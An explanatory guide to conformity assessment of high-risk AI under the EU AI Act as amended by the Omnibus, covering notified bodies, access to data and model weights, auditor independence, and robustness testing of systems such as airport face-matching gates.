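The position will be less clear when the Commission has cited standards for some requirements but not others, for example one on training data while the robustness standard is still in draft. Article 43(1) does not specify whether the notified body must examine the whole system or only its robustness in that case. Only the rule on restricted standards limits the notified body to one part, which suggests that it must examine everything in the other situations. A provider that hopes for a narrower assessment should get the notified body's written agreement before relying on it.

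Once standards cover every requirement, the obligation to use a third party largely disappears. A provider that has applied the standards in full may use internal control instead, and no outsider checks beforehand whether it has done so. A buyer of face-recognition software in 2030 therefore cannot assume that a notified body has examined it.

### Police, border and asylum authorities

A provider that needs a notified body for a biometric system can normally choose any qualified one. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, will put the system into service, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is the public authority that checks AI systems already on the market. For police and border systems, member states must give this role to their data protection authority or to another body with similar guarantees of independence. For EU institutions,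 the European Data Protection Supervisor has this role.

A public authority would therefore review the airport gate that searches a police database. This removes the commercial pressure that distorted the audits in Gujarat, because the authority does not compete for the manufacturer's business. But the same office would approve the gate and later supervise it, and officials may be slow to find fault with a system they approved. Data protection authorities also employ more lawyers than engineers who can test a face matcher in low sun, so some will probably have to hire laboratories.

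The rule has limited reach because it applies only where Article 43 requires or allows a notified body. For example, Annex III lists software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence and software that helps migration officials examine asylum claims. These systems fall under points 6 and 7, so their providers assess them without a notified body.

### The other seven areas of Annex III

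Under Article 43(2), internal control is the only procedure for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment, credit and the courts. The paragraph makes no exception for missing standards. Without a robustness standard, the provider of a biometric system must therefore use an outside assessor, while the provider of a recruitment tool chooses its own method and no outside assessor reviews it.

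Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the assessment by a notified body to any of the seven areas without a new law. It does this through a delegated act, a legal act it adopts itself. Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period. Before adopting one, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

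Both criteria make an early extension unlikely. The rules for these systems will not apply until December 2027, so there is no record of how well internal control works. Notified bodies for AI are only now applying for designation. The first criterion is also hard to judge from providers' own files. As with the sepsis alarm, finding out whether self-assessment is failing would require outside tests of recruitment or credit software.

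Systems exempt under Article 6(3), such as a program that only converts CVs into a common format, do not even need internal control. National authorities can ask to see the document in which the provider explains why the exemption applies. The Omnibus deleted the EU database field in which providers had to summarise that explanation, so the public can now see that a provider has claimed an exemption, and on which condition, but not its reasoning. A buyer who wants to know why nobody assessed the system's robustness can ask the provider for the full document.

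### Products under Section A

AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if product law requires a third-party assessment. The AI Act then adds requirements for the assessor to check.

The Omnibus narrowed this condition. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment does not count if the product needs it only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless sensor might use AI to switch off an electric cooker when someone forgets a pan. If radio law requires an outside assessment only because of the sensor's transmitter, the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even though a failure could start a fire.

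If the AI is high-risk, the new Article 43(3) applies. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, but the assessment must also cover the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, including robustness, and the quality management system. The manufacturer may combine this system with the one it already keeps under product law. A notified body that had tested only a lift's brakes and cables, for example, would also have to examine whether the AI that monitors the lift's doors still works when a sensor is dirty.

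EU medical device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Every device from class IIa upwards needs an assessment by a notified body, and a sepsis alarm sold in the EU would need one too. Software in class I generally needs no notified body, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

Some product laws let manufacturers choose between assessing their own products and using a third party. A toy manufacturer, for example, may assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Under Article 43(3), it may do so for a toy with high-risk AI only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. Under the same paragraph, the presence of high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require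 the manufacturer to choose a third-party procedure.

These two sentences seem to conflict while there is no robustness standard. The manufacturer cannot meet the condition for self-assessment, so it must go to a notified body solely because the toy contains AI. Recital 20 of the amending law, in the Official Journal of the European Union, suggests a way to reconcile them, under which the manufacturer can still self-assess a toy that contains AI, but only if it follows standards for both the toy and the AI. On this reading, a manufacturer that plans to sell such a toy in late 2028 should budget for a notified body in case the AI standards are late.

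The product procedure also takes priority when a system falls under both annexes. For example, a doll that reads a child's mood from their voice is both a toy and an emotion recognition system under point 1 of Annex III, so its manufacturer follows toy law. If the product law allows self-assessment without any condition about standards, as medical device law generally does for class I, the Act's wording could let a biometric system avoid the notified body that Article 43(1) would otherwise require. The legislators may not have intended that result, and a provider that relied on it would be taking a risk.

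Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess the AI requirements if an authority has checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article that sets this deadline gives no end date for their power to assess in the meantime, but Recital 18 describes that power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for products apply. A manufacturer that books an assessment for the summer of 2028 should ask whether its notified body expects to have the new designation by then.

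Some of these assessments might also stop covering robustness. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that identify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the matching requirements, including those of Article 15, for the products concerned. Separately, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not those on robustness.

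### Machinery and the proposal on medical devices

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws, so Articles 15 and 43 do not apply. The legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules while keeping the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

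EU legislators required the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They need not reflect Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, so machinery law alone determines who carries out the assessment. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer may use the harmonised standards or common specifications written for the AI Act.

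The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has stricter rules for some AI than the AI Act has for most Annex III systems. It always requires third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems embedded in a machine, even if the manufacturer applies standards.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data in the factory and no longer changes. Read literally, the term describes only systems that keep learning in use. A broader reading would include any safety function learned from examples, because engineers cannot inspect it line by line whether or not it keeps learning. The choice of reading may make little practical difference for a device that detects people near a robot. Devices for detecting the presence of people are on the regulation's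 second list, and manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Without such standards or specifications, a manufacturer of a learned detector would need an outside assessor on either reading.

Until the AI requirements take effect, that assessor will apply the regulation's general rules, which require control systems to withstand outside influences and reasonably foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. These rules do not mention training data or distribution shift, so for about 18 months the assessment will depend largely on how the assessor interprets them.

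Medical devices may follow machinery into Section B. The Commission proposed the move on 16 December 2025 in COM(2025) 1023, a reform of the device laws. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states adopted their position in the Council on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, and medical devices remain in Section A until a new law changes Annex I.

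On the day of the Council's decision, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, objected in *Medizinprodukte* to fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements. It would prefer lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record. Its members earn money from device assessments and so have an interest in keeping them, although that does not make the objection wrong.

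Moving devices to Section B would not by itself end outside assessment, because device law would still require notified bodies for the higher classes. Changes to the classification rules could matter more. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, mentions relaxed rules for certain devices among the most discussed changes. If a diagnostic program dropped to a class that needs no notified body, it would lose its outside assessor. It would also cease to be high-risk under Article 6(1), so the AI Act's robustness requirement would no longer apply to it.

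### The AI Office and very large platforms

The Omnibus made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. This excludes systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month.

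Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment that a system in either group needs. In practice this mainly concerns biometrics, because the rest of Annex III is assessed through internal control and the first group excludes products. For example, a company that builds an emotion-recognition service on its own multimodal model would apply to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does it badly.

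Under this arrangement, as in the Gujarat reform, the provider no longer picks its assessor. But it still pays the notified body directly, whereas auditors in Gujarat received a fixed fee from a central fund. The notified body may also want the provider as an ordinary client for other products.

The Act does not make clear who assesses a face-search system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and sells to the police. Article 43(1) points to the national market surveillance authority, and Article 75(1e) points to the AI Office. Article 75's exception for law enforcement refers to systems that police authorities provide, but here the police only use the system.

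Under recital 32, when an AI system is inside a very large platform, the Commission is to look first at what the company has already done to comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

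Such an audit does not replace a robustness review. The auditor checks whether the platform met its duties under the Digital Services Act, which concern matters such as illegal content, elections and the protection of minors. If a professional network ranks job applicants with AI, its auditor might ask whether the network considered discrimination, but does not have to test whether the ranking changes when an applicant saves the same CV in another file format.

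### Emergencies

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorisation is temporary, and the authority may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. The provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

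In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. After an attack, for example, officers could act on matches from a face-search system before anyone outside the provider has checked its error rate in poor light, and discarding the results later would not undo an arrest. For products under Section A, only the emergency exceptions in the product law apply.

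### Why the dates moved

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates follow separate rules.

Recital 40 attributes the delay to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

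The Omnibus postponed only the sections on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 43 is in a later section that has applied since August 2026, but it has no practical effect until there are high-risk systems and requirements to assess. Notified bodies can apply for designation in the meantime.

The new dates are fixed. The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply once standards and other support were ready, or by the present dates at the latest, but the final law dropped that condition. If robustness standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, the rules will apply anyway. Every provider of a new biometric system would then need a notified body at about the same time, and few such bodies may be ready.

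### Five systems put through the procedure

The table assumes that no harmonised standard or common specification for robustness is available when the rules begin to apply.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale | AI robustness rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Annex III, point 4 | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scorer for individuals | Annex III, point 5 | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
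| Remote face identification at a stadium | Annex III, point 1 | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the police put it into service | 2 December 2027 |
| Skin-lesion classifier | Annex I, Section A | A notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Person detector on an industrial robot | Annex I, Section B | A notified body, under machinery law | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

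*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists the first three among its examples of high-risk uses. The provider of the CV-ranking tool cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), because scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling. If the tool runs inside a very large platform, the AI Office supervises it, but the provider still carries out the assessment.

A bank that builds its own credit scorer would be its provider, deployer and assessor. The bank's obligations would also depend on the software's purpose. Annex III covers software that judges whether an individual is likely to repay, but it excludes software that detects financial fraud and does not cover the scoring of companies. A bank that used the same unreliable income data for all three purposes would have to meet Article 15 only for the software that scores individuals.

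At the stadium, whether a system needs third-party assessment depends on where the cameras point. A system that scans the stands for banned supporters identifies people without their active involvement, so a notified body must assess it. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude the entrance camera, so Article 43 does not apply to it, even if both cameras use the same face-matching software. Police may not be allowed to use the system in real time, because the Act bans most real-time face identification for law enforcement in public places.

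That distinction could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are open to revision after a public consultation. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines are not binding law, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them, so a provider whose classification departs from them should record its reasons.

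A notified body must assess the skin-lesion classifier because a missed melanoma can kill, which puts the software well above class I. The assessment must cover robustness, for example whether the classifier works on photographs from a different phone or on darker skin. If the device reform moves medical devices to Section B of Annex I, a notified body would still assess the classifier, but the robustness requirement would have to come from device law.

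The robot's detector is a safety component because its purpose is to stop the arm before it hits somebody. Software that just plans faster movements for the arm would be a safety component only if its failure could endanger a worker, for instance because it can override the detector's stop signal.

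## Who carries out the review and what access they get

To become a notified body, a testing company applies to a national authority, which checks whether the company is independent and competent. A notified body may read a provider's documents and data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model itself. A reviewer whom a hospital or an airport hires voluntarily has these rights only if a contract grants them.

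### How a testing company becomes a notified body

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. Under Article 28 (in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text), the authority may not carry out conformity assessments or sell consultancy. The officials who decide on an application must not have examined the applicant. A state may leave the examination to its national accreditation body, a public organisation that checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers.

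The company applies to the authority in its own member state and describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it can judge. After the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of its choice, they have two months to object, or two weeks if the company has an accreditation certificate, which is optional.

Accreditors apply different standards to testing laboratories, inspectors, auditors of management systems and certifiers of products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, report that the association of European accreditors recommends the standard for product certifiers, EN ISO/IEC 17065, for assessments under Annex VII. In these assessments, the assessor has to judge a product's technical documentation as well as the provider's management system. Somebody trained only in management systems could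 confirm that a provider has a procedure for testing its face matcher in poor light, but couldn't judge whether the tests were good. The recommendation is not binding.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting work that could compromise their judgement. A firm that advised a provider on its robustness tests could not then assess the results. The article does not mention sister companies, so it is less clear how far a group may own both a notified body and a consultancy.

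A notified body must also have enough permanently available staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. It can hire outsiders for particular tasks, such as a laboratory to make masks that fool face matchers, but it stays responsible for their work and must be able to evaluate it. The laboratory must also meet Article 31, and the provider must agree to its involvement. The provider can therefore reject a laboratory known for finding flaws, but the notified body can still refuse the certificate if it cannot verify the system another way.

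### The codes in Annex XIV

A body's designation covers only certain types of AI system. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types in a new Annex XIV, and recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains how the codes work. One code gives the product law or the biometric category, and a second gives the technology. The body needs competence in both.

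| System | Product or biometric code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Face search in a stadium | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that infers callers' moods from their voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| Skin-lesion classifier | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Talking doll with a safety function, built on a language model | AIP 0102, toys | AIH 0301, generative AI |

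Recruitment and credit software has no codes because notified bodies have no role in assessing it. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, come under AIH 0401, a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Most current agents run on language models, which AIH 0301 covers, so a notified body that wants to assess agents would be wise to apply for both codes.

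The codes describe what a system is made of, but not which of its properties the body can test. A body with the code for images may have long experience measuring accuracy but no experience attacking a face matcher. A provider or buyer should ask the body for examples of robustness tests it has run on similar systems.

### Deadlines and capacity

Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices or lifts must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, the amended Article 43(3) lets them assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked that they meet the requirements on independence, conflicts of interest, competence and staff in four paragraphs of Article 31. They can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the product law if the product law provides a joint procedure. A single AI designation then covers every Section A product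 law under which they already work.

No company can apply until its country has an authority to receive the application. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in choosing their authorities a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were late in appointing the authorities responsible for assessors of AI medical devices.

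BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first to obtain accreditation for auditing high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms a company's competence, but the company also needs a designation before it may issue certificates under the Act. The Commission must publish a current list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. Providers should use that list, rather than testing companies' announcements, to see how many bodies are available and to find one with the right pair of codes before booking an assessment.

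### From application to certificate

Suppose a company sells software that searches the stands of a stadium for banned supporters. No robustness standard exists, so the company must go through the procedure in Annex VII:

1. The company applies to a notified body with a description of its quality management system and the technical documentation of every AI system under it. It declares that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. It might check, for example, who has to approve a new version of the face matcher and whether anyone repeats the low-light tests first.
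2. The company also applies for an assessment of the software's technical documentation. Annex IV lists what this must contain, including the origin of the training data, the metrics for robustness and why they are appropriate, the cybersecurity measures, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the notified body has to accept.
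3. Where relevant and necessary for its work, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if need be through a remote connection. Validation data are the data that developers use to tune a model during development.
4. The notified body may demand further evidence or further tests from the company. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
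5. If all this is still not enough, the notified body may ask for access to the model and its relevant parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training.
6. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. The certificate must state the conclusions and any conditions for its validity. If the training data were the problem, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again. It can appeal against a decision.

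A notified body can issue the certificate without running the software if it is satisfied with the company's own reports. How easily the assessor is satisfied therefore determines whether the review goes beyond reading documents. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had similar discretion in the PIP breast implant case. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask which tests the notified body did itself.

Step 5 is allowed only if access is necessary, the notified body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system, and it gives reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets also applies. These conditions make sense for a provider whose model is its main asset, but they are poorly suited to some robustness questions. To assess resistance to attack, the assessor often needs the model's parameters first, because tests without them can take weeks and still provide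 little evidence.

A notified body that expects to need access to the model's parameters should gather support for its request from the start. It can record which attacks it tried through ordinary queries, which questions the results left open, and which test on the parameters would answer them. A request that gives a specific reason is stronger than one that only says the body would like to examine the weights. For example, the body could point out that anyone who steals a camera unit can copy the model inside it, and that only a test with the parameters shows what such a thief could do.

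### What applies to products under Annex I

For products in Section A of Annex I, the amended Article 43(3) adds parts of Annex VII to the procedure in product law. The assessor of a skin-lesion classifier therefore has the same access to data, the same power to demand or run tests, and the same access to the model as a last resort (points 4.3 to 4.5). The rules on the quality management system (point 3), on retraining after a refusal over training data (the fifth paragraph of point 4.6) and on surveillance after approval (point 5) also apply. The other rules on applications and certificates do not apply, because product law has its own.

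This combination was in doubt until the summer of 2026. The original Act applied the points on data, tests and models to product assessors but did not require them to examine the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because much then depends on how the manufacturer handles changes and unexpected behaviour. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added examination of the quality management system but deleted the other points. Under some product laws, an assessor could then have approved the manufacturer's organisation without testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both parts were necessary, and the final law includes both.

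Machinery is in Section B, so none of Annex VII applies to it. Someone assessing a robot's person detector therefore has only the powers that machinery law provides. The AI requirements planned for machinery do not have to add a right to see data and models.

### What each kind of access can reveal

A reviewer with query access only sends inputs to the system and observes the outputs. This is enough to measure how often a border gate fails in low sun, and it tests the whole gate as travellers will use it. The reviewer learns more if the outputs include scores as well as decisions. Suppose the gate opens when the similarity between a face and a passport photograph is at least 0.60, and a traveller scores 0.85 in good light and 0.62 in low sun. A reviewer who sees only whether the gate opens would record two successes and miss that a slightly lower sun will shut the traveller out.

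Queries rarely show why a system failed. If the gate rejects somebody, the cause may be the camera, the software that finds the face in the image or the matcher, and each needs a different repair. Queries are also unlikely to uncover faults that appear only with a rare input, such as a pair of glasses that an attacker has linked to one passport. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, it can see which requests come from the reviewer and could treat them differently.

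Documents and data show whether the provider's figures mean what they seem to mean. A common flaw is overlap, where the same people appear in the training photographs and the test photographs. Suppose 30% of the people in the test were also in the training data. The matcher fails on 1% of those familiar faces and on 5% of new ones:

reported error = 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

At the airport nearly every face is new, so the error rate will be close to 5%. The provider's report would look correct, and a reviewer could find the overlap only by comparing the two data sets. The data can also show that all the photographs come from indoor cameras, or that somebody added a suspicious batch from an unknown source.

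Access to the model's parameters, also called weights, matters most for attacks. An attacker who wants to alter an image so that the matcher takes one person for another needs to know which changes raise the similarity score. The gradient shows how much the score would rise or fall if each value in the image changed slightly. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. A reviewer without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, which takes 37,633 queries including one for the unaltered image. At five seconds a query, a single step of the attack would take more than two days, and an attack usually needs many steps. A reviewer with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the model.

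Better query methods need far fewer attempts, but a reviewer who finds no successful attack with them has learned less than one who finds none with gradients. If the model never leaves the provider's servers, the provider can fairly object that real impostors do not have the weights either. The objection is weaker if the model is stored in equipment that thieves can steal or customers can take apart.

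The development process is the hardest thing to reconstruct from outside. Reviewers can use test logs, earlier versions and interviews with engineers to find out, for example, that the provider tried six robustness metrics and reported the most favourable one, or that it left a known weakness in low light unfixed because the release date was close. Point 5 of Annex VII requires the provider to let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems.

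*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out much of this argument. It observes that recent audits of the most advanced AI systems had mostly relied on queries. It argues that access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks and closer study of how the model works, while access to code, documentation and internal test results helps auditors examine the development process and choose better tests. The paper is about AI audits in general, not conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Act gives notified bodies much of the access the paper calls for, but allows access to the model's internals only as a last resort.

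None of these kinds of access replaces another. A reviewer who has the weights still does not know where the training photographs came from, and one who has read every document may not notice that the airport gate runs an older version of the software.

### Giving access without giving the model away

Providers fear that a reviewer will leak a model or have it stolen. To reduce this risk, the reviewer can work at the provider's premises on a computer with no outside connection. Alternatively, the reviewer can use an interface that lets them request gradients or run attacks but not copy the parameters. Casper and colleagues discussed both kinds of safeguard, as well as legal ones such as confidentiality duties.

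Later research has addressed cases where the reviewer also has secrets, such as test images that the provider could train its next version on if it saw them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The provider loads the model, the reviewer loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The processor produces a signed record of which model and which test it ran. The researchers built a prototype and used it on an openly available language model.

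This method could solve the old problem of confirming that a certificate applies to the model in use, since the signed record contains a fingerprint of the tested model that anyone can compare with the current version. It does not help with a badly chosen test. It also covers only the model, so somebody still has to check the gate's camera, lighting and door.

Personal data can also be an obstacle. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party gets access to the data. A voluntary reviewer testing whether a face matcher fails more often on darker skin may therefore have to write the test and let the provider's staff run it on the data. The Act does not specify how to reconcile the Article 4a condition with a notified body's right to full access.

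### When the provider chooses and pays

Except in the special cases for police, border authorities and the AI Office, the provider chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

AI assessors have hardly started work, so there is little direct evidence about them, but credit ratings offer a useful comparison. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. In 1974 Standard & Poor's also began to charge the companies, and its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The two agencies may have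 differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings. This is consistent with the Gujarat trial, where auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

The Act has several rules to prevent lenient reviews. A provider may not apply to two notified bodies at once and keep the better result. A notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the other notified bodies, so a provider cannot apply to another one without it knowing about the refusal. It is less clear whether this duty applies if the provider withdraws its application just before a refusal. The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

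All these rules work only if someone notices a poor assessment, and the threat of losing a licence did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Article 31 does not require that notified bodies be assigned at random, be paid fixed fees or have their tests repeated by a second body. The notifying authority may ask for a notified body's files, including the provider's documentation, and could use them to have a sample of robustness tests repeated. This would probably do more to keep assessments honest than requiring further declarations of independence.

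### When the AI Office entrusts the work

For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can take it away at once if the work is inadequate. This gives the notified body a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider. In an ordinary assessment, an authority's main sanction is to act against the body's designation, which is slower and so severe that officials may hesitate to do it.

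The provider's direct payment to the notified body matters less when the provider cannot choose the body, but Article 75(1e) does not say how the Commission selects it or who sets the fee. If the Commission accepted the provider's suggestion and let the provider and the body agree on a fee, the arrangement would differ little from the ordinary one. Rotation among qualified bodies and a fixed scale of fees would make the body independent of the provider in practice, and the article rules out neither.

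Checking the notified body's work takes skilled staff. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for all its new supervision tasks, including conformity assessments, and would fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, just as it gained powers over the most advanced general-purpose models. The Office will probably have little time to repeat a notified body's tests on an emotion-recognition service.

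### Getting the same access by contract

A hospital that wants an outside review of its sepsis alarm, or an employer that wants its recruitment software reviewed, has to negotiate the access that Annex VII gives a notified body by law. The buyer needs a clause in the purchase contract that obliges the provider to cooperate, because the provider is not a party to the buyer's contract with the reviewer. The provider may also need the consent of companies that supply parts of the system, such as the underlying model.

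The purchase contract should cover at least these points:

- The provider hands over the documentation listed in Annex IV, including complete test logs and the results of failed tests.
- The reviewer may examine the training, validation and test data, or run programs on them remotely where privacy or secrecy prevents direct access.
- The reviewer may run its own tests on the version that the buyer will use, with the scores visible, and the parties record a digital fingerprint of that version.
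- The provider grants access to gradients or weights, in a secure setting, if the reviewer meets conditions that the parties have agreed in advance.
- The reviewer may interview the engineers who built and tested the system.
- The provider may correct factual errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but it cannot veto the findings or stop the reviewer from reporting a danger to the authorities.

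The buyer can improve on Annex VII on some of these points, since it does not have to treat access to the model as a last resort. It should ask for gradients at the outset if the system is a likely target of attack, such as a border gate. For a sepsis alarm, where the main risk is that the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, the weights are less useful than a few months of scores from the hospital's own wards.

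The contract should make the reviewer's fee payable whatever the result. The reviewer should disclose any recent work for the provider and agree not to take on more for some time after the review. If the provider itself commissions the review to show to customers, it can make the review more credible by letting a customer or an industry association choose the reviewer and by promising in advance to publish the result.

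A voluntary review cannot replace a certificate where the Act requires one, and a provider that assesses itself remains responsible for its declaration of conformity. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, does not protect a company from liability for a defective product. A provider with a certificate may therefore want a deeper review than the notified body carried out.

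Buyers get the best terms for access before they sign a contract. A provider competing for a hospital's order has a reason to open its test logs, but once it has a five-year contract it can reply that its documentation is confidential.

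## Testing against ordinary variation and faults

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies but does not prescribe tests. A reviewer has to work them out from the system's intended purpose and the place where people will use it.

### From intended purpose to test plan

Suppose the instructions for the border gate give its purpose as checking travellers at airport border crossings. The reviewer can turn that sentence into a test plan in five steps:

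1. List the conditions of use, such as light, cameras, passports and kinds of traveller. The instructions are a start, but a day at the airport and a talk with the officers will add more.
2. Note the range of each condition, including extremes that occur every week.
3. Go through the provider's training and test data and mark the conditions that are missing or rare.
4. Collect real inputs for those conditions where possible, and simulate the rest.
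5. Write down what the system should do in each case before testing it. Sometimes the right response is to refuse and call an officer.

For the gate, part of the plan might look like this:

| Condition at the airport | In the manufacturer's data | Source of test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the traveller | Missing | Volunteers at the gate on clear winter afternoons |
| Very tall travellers and wheelchair users | Rare | Volunteers recruited for their height or wheelchair |
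| Passport photographs nearly ten years old | Rare | Volunteers who bring old passports |
| Dirty lens | Missing | A smeared filter in front of the camera |
| Police database slow or unreachable | Missing | A test copy with the connection cut |

For a program that reads X-rays, the list of variations to test would start with hospitals, scanner models and patient groups. For recruitment software, it would include CV languages, file formats and unusual careers.

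Conditions also occur in combination. Four levels of light, three heights, two camera positions, six age groups, and glasses or no glasses give 4 × 3 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 288 combinations, too many to try with volunteers. Software testers often test only enough combinations to cover every pair of values at least once, which here takes 24. This will catch a gate that fails on tall people in low sun, but it may miss one that fails only on tall people with glasses in low sun. The reviewer should therefore add any three-way combination that the engineers or officers have reason to suspect.

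### An average that hides a failing group

The basic measure is still the drop in performance between reference data, usually the provider's own test set, and data from the new conditions. Worst-group performance is the lowest result among the groups the reviewer has defined. A group can be a kind of person, a site, a condition or a combination of these.

Suppose the gate correctly accepted 99% of genuine travellers in the laboratory, with or without glasses. At the airport, 10,000 genuine travellers use it:

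| Group | Travellers | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glasses, other light | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Glasses, other light | 3,200 | 48 | 1.5% |
| No glasses, low sun | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| Glasses, low sun | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 176 | 1.8% |

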